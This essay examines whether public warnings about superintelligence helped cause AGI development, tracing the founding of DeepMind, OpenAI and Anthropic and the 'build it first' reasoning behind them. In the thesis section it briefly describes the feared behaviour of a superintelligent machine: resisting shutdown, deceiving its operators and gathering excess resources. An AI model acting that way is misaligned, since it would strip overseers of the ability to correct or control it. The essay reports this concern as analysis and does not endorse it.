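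Newspapers mostly reported the 2023 survey as finding a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was one of the critical responses. Experts in machine learning are not necessarily good forecasters, and only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but weaker reasons to doubt that the same people feel both hope and fear, unless such people were especially likely to reply.

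Belief in very fast progress seems to be stronger among people closer to the work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at the leading companies were more inclined than academics to believe in explosive growth. Working there may have persuaded them, or people who already believed in an intelligence explosion may have taken jobs where they expected it to happen.

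Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They most often raised concerns about rapid progress out of public view and the concentration of power, so many of them feared that someone would succeed in gaining the great power AI could offer.

### What reading a warning does

Surveys can show which beliefs go together, but it takes an experiment to show what a warning changes. In the largest relevant experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that talk of catastrophe did not distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its possible benefits. Participants remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

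The results do not show whether the catastrophic headlines made readers see AI as more powerful or want to build it. The design would suit the first question well, since a researcher could ask all participants how powerful AI will become and check whether the frightening headlines raised their estimates as much as the hopeful ones did.

An experiment on whether warnings make people want to build superintelligence would be much harder, because the claim that warnings sped up its development concerns very few people. If a warning turns one reader in 10,000 into a builder, showing one to all 10,800 participants would have produced about one builder, and no survey could distinguish that effect from chance. A study of computer science students or technology investors would be more likely to detect an effect, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

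Warnings also don't reach a random sample of the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked before the event began, put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in the 2023 survey gave an average of 16.2 per cent. The paper suggests that the difference is partly due to who chose to attend. Most people in such an audience already expect AI to become extremely powerful, so a speaker can teach them little about what there is to gain from building it.

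### Idea hazards and attention hazards

Bostrom's 2011 paper "Information Hazards" provides terms for this problem by sorting such hazards into types. A "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb might be enough to guide a capable physicist. An "attention hazard" arises when drawing attention to an already known idea makes it more likely that someone will act on it.

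Attention matters because anyone who wants to do harm has to choose among countless methods, most of which would fail, and a public warning can shorten the search. In a memo of April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his associates had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when their enemies kept expressing concern about how easy the weapons were to make. The acceleration claim mostly lacks this kind of evidence, in which the person making the decision names the warning as the reason at the time.

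The warnings about superintelligence pose almost no data hazard, since nobody could build AGI by following *Superintelligence*. They were an idea hazard for readers who had never considered that a machine might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. But Vinge had described superhuman machines in 1993, and Kurzweil's bestseller had been out for nine years when Bostrom's book was published. So for most people in technology, the book was at most an attention hazard, drawing notice to an idea that was already public.

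That could still have mattered. An ambitious founder in 2014 might have been choosing between rockets, fusion power, cures for ageing and AI. A philosopher's argument that superintelligence would settle all the other problems, for better or worse, would have been a strong reason to choose AI. Unlike a terrorist, such a founder would mean no harm, and would probably see the choice as a response to the warning.

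How much harm this does depends on which premises are true. If the first three are true and the fourth is false, the warning attracts people to something they can control, and the main remaining dangers are misuse and the concentration of power. If the third is false, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, the warning is mistaken and therefore isn't an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, though it may still lead investors to waste a great deal of money. The hazard is greatest when all four are true but readers believe only the first three, which is also when people most need the warning.

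Bostrom pointed out in "Information Hazards" (2011) that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because people infer that it must be valuable. He published *Superintelligence* three years later, so he already knew in general terms that a warning can draw people to the thing it warns about.

Another option is to warn only about lesser dangers that don't require belief in superintelligence, such as job losses and terrorists who use chatbots. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, rejects this approach in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* He argues that listeners notice when speakers hide what they think, that measures against deepfakes will not stop a superintelligence, and that there may be too little time to introduce the subject gradually. He adds that frankness works better. At one dinner, guests brought up AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied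 that he was more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, which he thought someone might create within three years.

Soares does not consider whether frank talk about superintelligence might attract more builders. He had little reason to in 2025, because AI companies were already telling investors and governments how powerful their machines would be. The question would have been much harder to dismiss in 2008, when most people who might fund or build AGI did not yet take it seriously.

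## What drew DeepMind's founders and first investors

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010, when most computer scientists still found talk of AGI embarrassing. DeepMind is the best-documented case of builders who knew the warnings, because Legg wrote and lectured about superintelligence before he tried to build it. This section covers the period from a talk he heard in 2000 to Google's purchase of the company in January 2014. The founders and investors may have been drawn by the promise of AGI, fear of it or scientific curiosity, and some were also lucky enough to meet the right person.

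### What Legg had heard

Legg was working for Ben Goertzel at Webmind when he heard Yudkowsky speak in 2000, and he has said the talk made him take superintelligence seriously. Hagey also wrote in WIRED in May 2025 that Yudkowsky inspired a DeepMind co-founder. But in 2000 Yudkowsky was about twenty and wanted the singularity to come as fast as possible. Goertzel, who had met him as a teenager, recalled in the profile that DT Next reprinted that Yudkowsky "seemed to think AGI was coming soon" and that only he was clever enough to create it. Legg is therefore very unlikely to have heard the talk as a warning against building AI.

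Legg named a different influence in an October 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He said that he formed his beliefs about when AGI would arrive after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in around 2001. The book convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use that computing power and data would become increasingly valuable, so people would probably find them. Better algorithms would in turn make chips and data more valuable and attract more investment. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and that this would eventually unlock AGI. At the end of 2011, the mean of his forecast was still 2028.

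The two accounts are compatible. Yudkowsky may have persuaded Legg that superintelligence mattered, and Kurzweil may have persuaded him that it was close enough to plan a career around. Goertzel was paying Legg to work on AGI. All three men were enthusiastic about AI at the time, so Legg's ambition by 2001 probably did not come from a warning about it.

Legg's fear is harder to date. He told Patel that he had worried about safety "well before DeepMind", but didn't say what started it. When Despres asked about his current interests in an early interview (*Interview with Shane Legg*), Legg listed the safety of advanced AI last, after bias in financial markets, learning algorithms and neural networks.

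### A thesis about intelligence and power

Legg went back to university in 2003, after some years as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, according to Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2009), a notice for one of his lectures. His doctoral thesis of 2008 had the same title as the lecture. Its main aim was to define intelligence mathematically, so that one could apply the same measure to a person, a program or a machine nobody has built yet. The formula is

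Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, μ is an environment it might find itself in, and V is the total reward it can expect to earn there. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that takes ten extra bits to describe has 1/1,024 of the weight.

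Nobody can calculate this sum exactly. It also depends on which kind of computer runs the programs, and Legg told Patel he had never settled on one. He came to think human intelligence in a human environment was the natural reference point.

Under this definition, intelligence is a kind of power, because a machine with a very high score can achieve its goals almost anywhere. Legg concluded at the end of the thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring unheard-of prosperity. TianPan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a chapter-by-chapter summary of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes the dangers Legg had in mind. A capable machine pursuing almost any goal would resist being switched off, deceive operators who tried to restrain it, and gather more resources than its task required.

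Legg had worked out the danger of superintelligence for himself and written about it before he co-founded DeepMind, and it did not put him off. The Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize after he finished his doctorate, but he disagreed with its remedy. The LessWrong page *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes an August 2009 blog post in which he described the institute's plan as a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought that betting on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" would almost certainly fail.

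A year before he helped to found DeepMind, Legg instead proposed something like a venture capital firm for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and meanwhile develop general ideas about safety. Once a team began to succeed, everyone would concentrate on making its design safe. Legg said the purpose of the plan was safety, but its first step was to pay people to build AGI. He understood the warnings and accepted that AGI was dangerous, but he drew a different practical conclusion.

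### Hassabis before the warnings

Hassabis seems to have wanted to build AI since he was a student. UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, an interview with Mallaby, describes him as a teenager at Cambridge in 1994, reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and formal systems. He concluded that logic alone would not be enough to build intelligence.

Hassabis's later choices fit this account. In 1998 he founded Elixir Studios, whose main game was supposed to simulate an Eastern European state with about a million citizens, each with beliefs and daily routines. The version released in 2003 was far smaller, and the studio closed in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience. His best-known finding was that patients with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble remembering, also have trouble imagining new experiences. According to TianPan.co, this suggested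 that intelligence depends on simulating possible futures, which was a clue to what a general-purpose AI would need.

Hassabis explains his motives in almost religious terms. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that one afternoon in a London park, Hassabis described reality as "screaming at me, calling at me to understand it" and said that understanding it would bring him closer to what he would call God. He wants AGI as a scientific instrument, much as a physicist wants a particle accelerator.

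Curiosity explains why Hassabis wanted to build AGI, but not why he expected to decide humanity's fate. He may have got that idea from *Ender's Game*, which he read during his doctorate. In the novel, the military trains a brilliant boy on a space station to save the human race, and according to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that someone had finally written a book about him. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis's wish to surpass Einstein as a scientist conflicts with his wish to be at the centre of events, like Ender. The review also quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

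### The lecture that brought them together

Mallaby told Ferriss that a lecture Legg gave in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind". Legg said in the lecture that algorithms were getting stronger, data was piling up online and computers were getting faster, and that together these were leading to an intelligence explosion. A video shows him smiling towards the end as he said that the machines might do things people could not control. When an audience member asked for the antidote, he repeated the question, "How do we stop it?", and giggled. Mallaby thinks he laughed because annihilation is too absurd to contemplate seriously.

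Hassabis already wanted to build AGI, and had spent years preparing to, before the warning that on this account led to the company. He lacked people who shared his ambition, at a time when mainstream computer scientists regarded anyone who talked about AGI with scepticism or pity. Someone willing to say in public that AI might overpower humanity evidently thought AGI was possible, so the warning may have helped two people who already agreed to find each other. A lecture on how to build AGI would have done this just as well.

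Hassabis may also have learned about the danger from Legg. TianPan.co reports that Hassabis had already sensed the stakes for philosophical reasons, while Legg had recognized them through theory. If that is right, Legg gave him better arguments for a concern he already had. A record of Hassabis's views on safety from around 2007 would help, but the published accounts rely on what he said much later.

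Suleyman was a close friend of Hassabis's younger brother, and Hassabis reportedly pitched the company to him over a game of poker. Suleyman had left Oxford at nineteen, helped start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, and advised the Mayor of London on human rights. He wanted AI to be useful to people quickly. This account contains no evidence that he had read Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

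### Thiel and the introduction

The founders went to America to find money, and Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit in August 2010, where both gave talks. The programme in *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists a talk by Hassabis on combining neuroscience with machine learning as "a new approach to AGI" and one by Legg on universal measures of intelligence. Legg also sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel.

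Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post written days after the Summit, calls Legg's talk the most interesting of the conference. Legg had turned his formula into a test that could automatically score AI programs on more than a thousand environments, and he said he had done much of the work in the previous week. The post doesn't mention danger. Legg had ended a London lecture with a nightmare scenario less than a year earlier, but he apparently talked about science at the Summit, where the audience included people who might fund him.

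According to a review of the biography in the newsletter Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Peter Thiel. Hassabis has told interviewers that he got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess, which both men had played seriously when young. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested $2.25 million.

An introduction is a social effect and doesn't show what the investor believed. To show that a warning persuaded Thiel, we would need evidence that he invested because he thought AGI was dangerous, or because someone describing the danger had convinced him of its power. He had known Yudkowsky's institute for five years when he invested. In 2007 he thought work on AI was too long-term for companies, but three years later he backed an AI company.

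Mallaby gives a venture capitalist's reasons for the change. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) reports that Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end, and that Thiel encouraged his partners to back such unlikely ideas. The LessWrong review adds that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was so contrarian. By late 2012 he declined to invest more, because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre complaint for that year. It is also an odd complaint for someone who believed that the first AGI would give its owner the world, since that prize would not shrink when other people noticed it, and it suggests that Thiel was buying a company he thought was undervalued.

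How much Yudkowsky's introduction mattered depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raised the founders' chance of getting money from Thiel from 60 to 90 per cent. It would then account for a third of their final chance. If it raised the chance from 10 to 90 per cent, it would account for nearly nine-tenths.

There is some evidence for each version. Hassabis and Legg were both speaking at a conference that Thiel helped pay for, and could probably have found someone else to introduce them. But they had few other potential investors. According to a passage Ferriss reads aloud from the biography, Hassabis's best prospect until then had been David Gammon, a financier with odd tastes. Gammon was interested because he saw "a deeply religious aspect to AGI" and thought of it as finding God's algorithm.

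### Musk and the journey to Mars

In 2012 Hassabis presented his plan as a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The original project was an enormous scientific achievement, but it began in fear of a German bomb and left one country with a weapon nobody else had. Hassabis was thinking of how it was organised. The LessWrong review quotes Mallaby's description of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working single-mindedly on safe superintelligence. Mallaby calls this a "singleton" scenario, although Bostrom's term refers to government of the whole world and Hassabis had a laboratory in mind.

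This was close to the plan Legg had rejected in 2009, when he wanted to fund several competing teams. The two founders agreed that AGI was dangerous and that they should build it, but they started with nearly opposite ideas of how to do it safely.

Elon Musk is the investor whose decision followed a warning most directly. He told Hassabis that he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity would survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that a rogue AI could follow people there, and Musk soon invested in DeepMind.

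Published versions of the conversation differ on who raised the danger. In Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair article, Musk was already afraid of AI and had given it as one reason for going to Mars, and Hassabis answered only that Mars would not be an escape from it. In a 2023 New York Times article, Musk had not considered the threat until Hassabis mentioned it, which makes that version a clear case of persuasion.

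The person who warned Musk was building the technology he warned about. A researcher with no company could have given Musk the same warning, but Musk would have had nothing to invest in. Musk has said that he invested to keep an eye on the technology, not to make money. If so, he invested out of fear, but his money still paid for engineers, as Thiel's did. In early 2014 he tried to buy the whole company, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity.

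Jaan Tallinn, who invested in 2011, had also heard warnings, in his case from Yudkowsky. So two of DeepMind's three best-known early backers, Tallinn and Musk, invested while worried about what the company might create. The third, Thiel, had heard about the danger and invested for other reasons. This supports the acceleration claim better than Yudkowsky's introduction does, although the introduction gets most of the attention. None of this evidence shows that DeepMind would have closed without Tallinn and Musk, or that no rival would have done its work if it had.

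The fear that attracted investors did much less to attract safety researchers. Legg told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, and that the man agreed to work on safety only part-time. He had already published on the subject, but thought that giving up his other AI research would hurt his career.

### The sale to Google

By 2013 DeepMind was short of money, and Hassabis disliked spending his time raising it. The LessWrong review says that Musk may have prompted Google's interest by boasting to Larry Page about his investment in DeepMind. If so, a conversation about the danger of AI indirectly led to the largest source of money that any AGI project had yet found. But Page had wanted AI for years, so he may not have needed prompting.

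Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who, Hassabis thought, did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. Estimates of the sale price vary. Reporters gave a minimum of $400 million, and TianPan.co gives $650 million. Hassabis's choice of the lower offer suggests that he cared more about building AGI than about getting rich.

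According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), DeepMind's founders made safety a formal condition of the sale to Google. Google had to keep their technology out of weapons and accept an independent committee to oversee the deployment of AGI. These demands are better evidence of sincere concern than anything the founders have said in interviews since, because Google could have refused to buy. They are not evidence that concern made the founders build AGI in the first place. Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has since compromised on the military commitment.

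### How far to trust the recollections

Most of what anyone knows about Hassabis's motives comes from Hassabis. The Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby works, says the two talked for more than thirty hours, but Mallaby only began questioning him in November 2022, twelve years after the company's founding. By then Hassabis had told the story of his lifelong quest many times. His career supports his account of an early interest in AI, but it doesn't show whether at seventeen he thought of AI as a route to God or as a fascinating programming problem.

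Accounts differ even on how Hassabis and Legg met. TBPN Digest reports that they met at a lecture on AI safety, while TianPan.co places their meeting at a neuroscience unit of University College London, where Legg had a research post. Both could be true if Legg gave the lecture there. The difference matters a little, because meeting at a safety lecture makes the danger of AI sound like the reason for founding the company.

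The lecture may be remembered as more accurate than it was. Mallaby told Ferriss that Legg predicted superintelligence for 2030, and praised him for being "unbelievably spot on". *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), written two days after Wood attended a very similar talk, describes Legg addressing about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October. The last of his 43 slides set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. These may have been two lectures, and a scenario is not a forecast. But people looking back from 2026 will find it easier to remember the date that could still prove right.

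In his interview with Patel, Legg made two remarks that weren't dishonest but made DeepMind's founding look more original and more careful than it was. He called DeepMind "the first AGI company", although he had worked at Webmind, which was trying to build AGI ten years earlier. He also said that DeepMind had always had a safety group, a few sentences after saying that it hired its first safety researcher in about 2013. He probably counted himself as the group until then. He was more cautious about whether DeepMind had sped up AI. He thought it had done so a little, but said he found it very hard to work out what would have happened otherwise.

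Legg's writing from the time is more useful because he did not yet know what would happen. In 2011, a year into running DeepMind, he answered written questions about AI risk. Asked how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, he replied, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He thought too few people were aware of the risk, but he called greater awareness a possible "double edged sword". He wrote that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

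## How the warnings became a reason to build first

Someone who doesn't want power can still conclude from a warning about superintelligence that they ought to build it. If AGI is coming anyway and could end in catastrophe, careful people may feel obliged to build it before careless people do. Founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have reasoned this way. When the danger is the motive, a more frightening warning can strengthen the case for building.

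### Building as a duty

The argument rests on four beliefs:

1. AGI would be very dangerous if careless people built it.
2. If careful people stay out, someone else will build it anyway.
3. Whoever builds it first will largely decide how things turn out.
4. The people making the argument would be more careful than that someone else.

Bostrom's book told readers both that superintelligence was dangerous and that being first to build it was important. The argument for building first depends mostly on the belief that someone else will build AGI, because without it careful people could keep everyone safe by doing nothing. Vinge defended that belief in 1993, arguing that a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it. But the belief is a forecast of what companies and governments will do, and theories about superintelligence don't help much with such forecasts.

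Suppose a rival is certain to build AGI and has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a more careful newcomer would have a 20 per cent chance. If the newcomer is sure to finish first, and that stops the rival, then entering the field lowers the risk to 20 per cent. The newcomer could think this worthwhile even without expecting a profit.

But if the rival had only a 60 per cent chance of ever building AGI, staying out would leave a risk of 18 per cent (0.6 × 30), and the careful project would make the world slightly more dangerous. A careful project can also add to the danger when the rival is certain to build, if the race makes both sides careless.

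### Altman's posts and his email to Musk

In February 2015, while running Y Combinator, Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post in which he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "the best thing I've seen on this topic". The post is better evidence of persuasion than his 2023 statement about Yudkowsky, because he wrote it before OpenAI existed and named the book.

*Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reprints a second post, which ends with Altman thanking several people for reading drafts. They included Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, and "especially" Dario Amodei. So people who knew Yudkowsky's arguments well were commenting on Altman's drafts, although he and Yudkowsky had apparently never met. But Altman had other reasons to take AI seriously. He had worked in Stanford's AI lab as a student, and he wrote that neural networks were performing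 better than he had expected.

In the second post, Altman asked governments to regulate superhuman AI. He wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first such machine seemed likely to be very important. He also proposed that the first machine should detect others under development but do nothing about them. Under that rule, a careful builder who finished first could not use the machine to stop a careless one, so being first would not be enough unless a government also stepped in.

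On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", the comparison Hassabis had used for DeepMind three years earlier. He proposed that a non-profit hold the technology for the world, and that the staff earn as much as they might at a successful start-up.

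Those three sentences contain nearly the whole argument. Altman gave no reason for thinking that AI was unstoppable and didn't explain what was wrong with Google, perhaps because Musk already agreed. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation". In June, Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to everything.

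In February, Altman had asked governments to act. In the June email, however, he proposed waiting until the project was under way to release a letter about regulation, partly because he thought more people would support it by then.

Musk had invested in DeepMind because he feared AI, but by February 2016 he feared DeepMind itself. He told his colleagues that month that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Sutskever answered that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. Musk's rule about competitors may be a good one in business, but people who follow it will nearly always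 find a reason to build first.

The sense of duty also helped with hiring. When DeepMind prepared large counter-offers in December 2015, Altman reported that OpenAI's recruits were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Some of them gave up a lot of money. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year each, plus a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Pay evidently mattered too, since OpenAI raised theirs by $100,000 the day after the launch.

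### An early objection

Objections to OpenAI's promise to spread AI as widely as possible reached its founders within weeks. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) compared the plan to preventing any country from monopolising nuclear weapons by sending every household instructions for making a bomb. Altman had argued that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, just as most people's goodness restrains criminals. The essay, which the Future of Life Institute reprinted, replies that both sides treat a superintelligence like a microwave when they keep asking who will "use" it.

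The argument for building first shifts attention from whether anyone can control a superintelligence to who should control it. A founder can have an answer to the question of who should without knowing whether control is possible.

In January 2016 an acquaintance of Musk's, whose name the published email leaves out, sent him the essay and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it attracted recruits, but that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup". Nobody in the published exchange discussed giving up the project.

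### What the founders said in court

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He testified that OpenAI existed because Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). He also said he had taken his fears about AI to President Obama in 2015 (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). If so, he had appealed to the government before he decided to build AI.

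The founders soon used the same argument against one another. By 2017 they had realised that a non-profit could not raise enough money, and Musk wanted to be chief executive with majority control. Brockman testified that Musk "said people needed to know he was in charge" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). The Tech Emails Files, an archive of documents from the case, includes an email in which colleagues agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship". They had reason to worry about Musk too. Altman testified that Musk wanted his control of OpenAI to pass to his children (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

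Musk left in 2018 and started xAI, a for-profit company, in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company in "the exact same space". The jury never decided whose account of the founders' motives was true, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

Altman has also described a much happier motive. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), he said he had always been interested in AI, had wanted Y Combinator to fund AGI projects, and had believed that building a beneficial AGI would be among the most exciting and positive things anyone could do. He mentioned neither Google nor extinction in that answer. Both motives may be genuine. But someone who already longs to build AGI will find it easy to believe he has a duty to, so the emails cannot show that Altman would have stayed out if he had never read a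 warning.

Brockman gives the clearest account of a founder encountering the warnings before he chose to build. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), he said he had run a weekly AI safety reading group at his previous employer, the payments company Stripe. The group discussed "various writings you could find online", probably including LessWrong posts, though he named no site or author. He thought helping AI to "go slightly better than it would without me" would be the best use of his career.

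He had wanted to work on AI for much longer than that. He had read Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence when he was learning to program, and was fascinated by its idea of a machine that learns like a child. He asked to do AI research at Harvard, but the methods of the time disappointed him, and he came back to the field after deep learning's successes from 2012 onward. He already had the ambition from reading Turing when the safety writings gave him a reason to think he was needed.

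### From MIRI's table to Anthropic

Dario Amodei heard MIRI's case in person before he worked in AI. On 27 October 2013, as a biophysics researcher at Stanford, he met Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, to argue about MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) summarized their disagreements. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that is told to produce smiling faces and covers the universe with them, and Amodei thought such failures implausible. Amodei also expected that it would not be too hard to examine the inside of a question-answering AI, and that people would rally behind safety fairly easily. Yudkowsky disagreed on both points.

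Amodei took the danger of superintelligence seriously but thought control was more achievable than Yudkowsky did, which made building it look more reasonable. His confidence that people would rally behind safety weakened the case for building it, since people would not need to race if they could cooperate.

Yudkowsky's own plan resembled what Amodei later did. In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) released with the summary, he says that civilisation doesn't seem to be handling the problem of friendly AI and that he doesn't expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". He also doubted that politicians could understand the danger. The lesson for listeners was that the rest of the world was unreliable and that a small, careful group should do the job itself.

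Yudkowsky wanted the group to design the system for safety from the ground up, a condition that the companies later dropped. He thought it would probably be impossible to add safety to a powerful AI afterwards. Muehlhauser asked how a team at a non-profit could possibly finish before the rest of the world built AGI, and Yudkowsky replied that he didn't really think in those terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have in effect answered Muehlhauser by building as fast as their rivals and trying to make the systems safe as they go.

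At OpenAI, Amodei worried about the kind of race that building first can cause. Alexander quotes a July 2017 podcast in which Amodei hoped that companies could cooperate, including those that would join "once they see how powerful AI is". His safety team then consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to start. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Hedley lost the argument, which may have affected how he remembers it, but his account fits Alexander's description of a long struggle between Amodei's side and Brockman's, which Brockman's side usually won.

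Amodei and his colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. He has said in interviews that they had their own vision of how to develop AI carefully, and that starting a company was more productive than arguing with someone else's vision. Musk says they left because they lost trust in Altman's leadership, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Anthropic argues publicly that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. It also hopes its example will push rivals to adopt better safety practices.

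OpenAI's founders set out to be the careful alternative to Google, and six years later OpenAI itself needed a careful alternative. Each new company makes it more certain that someone will build AGI anyway, so the next group will find the argument for building it first more convincing. Those already in the race feel unable to leave. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, said in a deposition that Hassabis had told him much the same, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

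In July 2026 Musk acknowledged that founding OpenAI, followed by Anthropic's split from it, had sped up the race he had hoped to slow down. He was in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, but he was also criticising his own decision. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) similarly suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. Both are judgements, but if they are right, Amodei's attempt to build AI more carefully also sped up its development.

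### How much the staff prove

The warnings could also have sped up AGI by drawing people to work at AI companies. The most familiar evidence comes from Kevin Roose, who wrote in a New York Times profile (reprinted by DT Next) that employees of these companies often credit Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel for their careers.

This is only an anecdote, though from an honest reporter. Roose doesn't say how many employees he means, so it could be 1 per cent of the staff or 20 per cent. He also doesn't say how many of them work on safety and how many on making the models more powerful, or what they would have done otherwise. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 employees called the novel an inspiration. If 450 of them would have gone into AI anyway, only 50 went into it because of the novel, and the companies could probably have filled most of those jobs with other people.

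The evidence is better for a few influential individuals. Brockman has described his own reading, and the record of Amodei's meeting with Yudkowsky dates from nearly three years before Amodei joined OpenAI. Both men did much to shape their companies, and losing either would have mattered more than losing fifty ordinary recruits.

### The advice not to build

Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to people who blame them for these companies. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they point out that they were warning against a race to build smarter-than-human AI years before the companies existed. They also argued against future founders' plans. They told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish, and before Amodei joined it, they advised him against his "relentless push to scale AIs up", which eventually led to today's language models.

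Their advice to Amodei was probably separate from the 2013 meeting, since the published summary doesn't mention scaling and Amodei was still working in biophysics then. The evidence for both private conversations is their own recollection about a decade later, and they have an obvious interest in remembering that they objected. Their account is still plausible, because it is consistent with Yudkowsky's despair at OpenAI's launch and the founders had certainly heard similar objections by January 2016.

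The two also reject the idea that careful builders would make much difference. Yudkowsky told Roose that some of Anthropic's employees were "noticeably better than the pack", but that this changed nothing and the law should treat every company alike. In the earlier example, a careful newcomer lowered the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 20 per cent. If the figures are instead 99 and 98 per cent, being careful makes almost no difference, and only stopping everyone would help. Yudkowsky and the founders therefore disagree mainly about how hard a superintelligence is to control, and someone who accepts his estimate has no reason to build first.

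### Whether the writers are answerable

If OpenAI's founders would not have started the company without ideas that came from Yudkowsky, those ideas helped bring it about, even though he objected.

It seems fair to blame writers for conclusions that follow from what they wrote, and for misreadings they could have foreseen and easily prevented. Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe, so it doesn't follow from his beliefs that one should build it first. To reach that conclusion, the founders also had to believe in their own competence, and he had told them that belief was mistaken.

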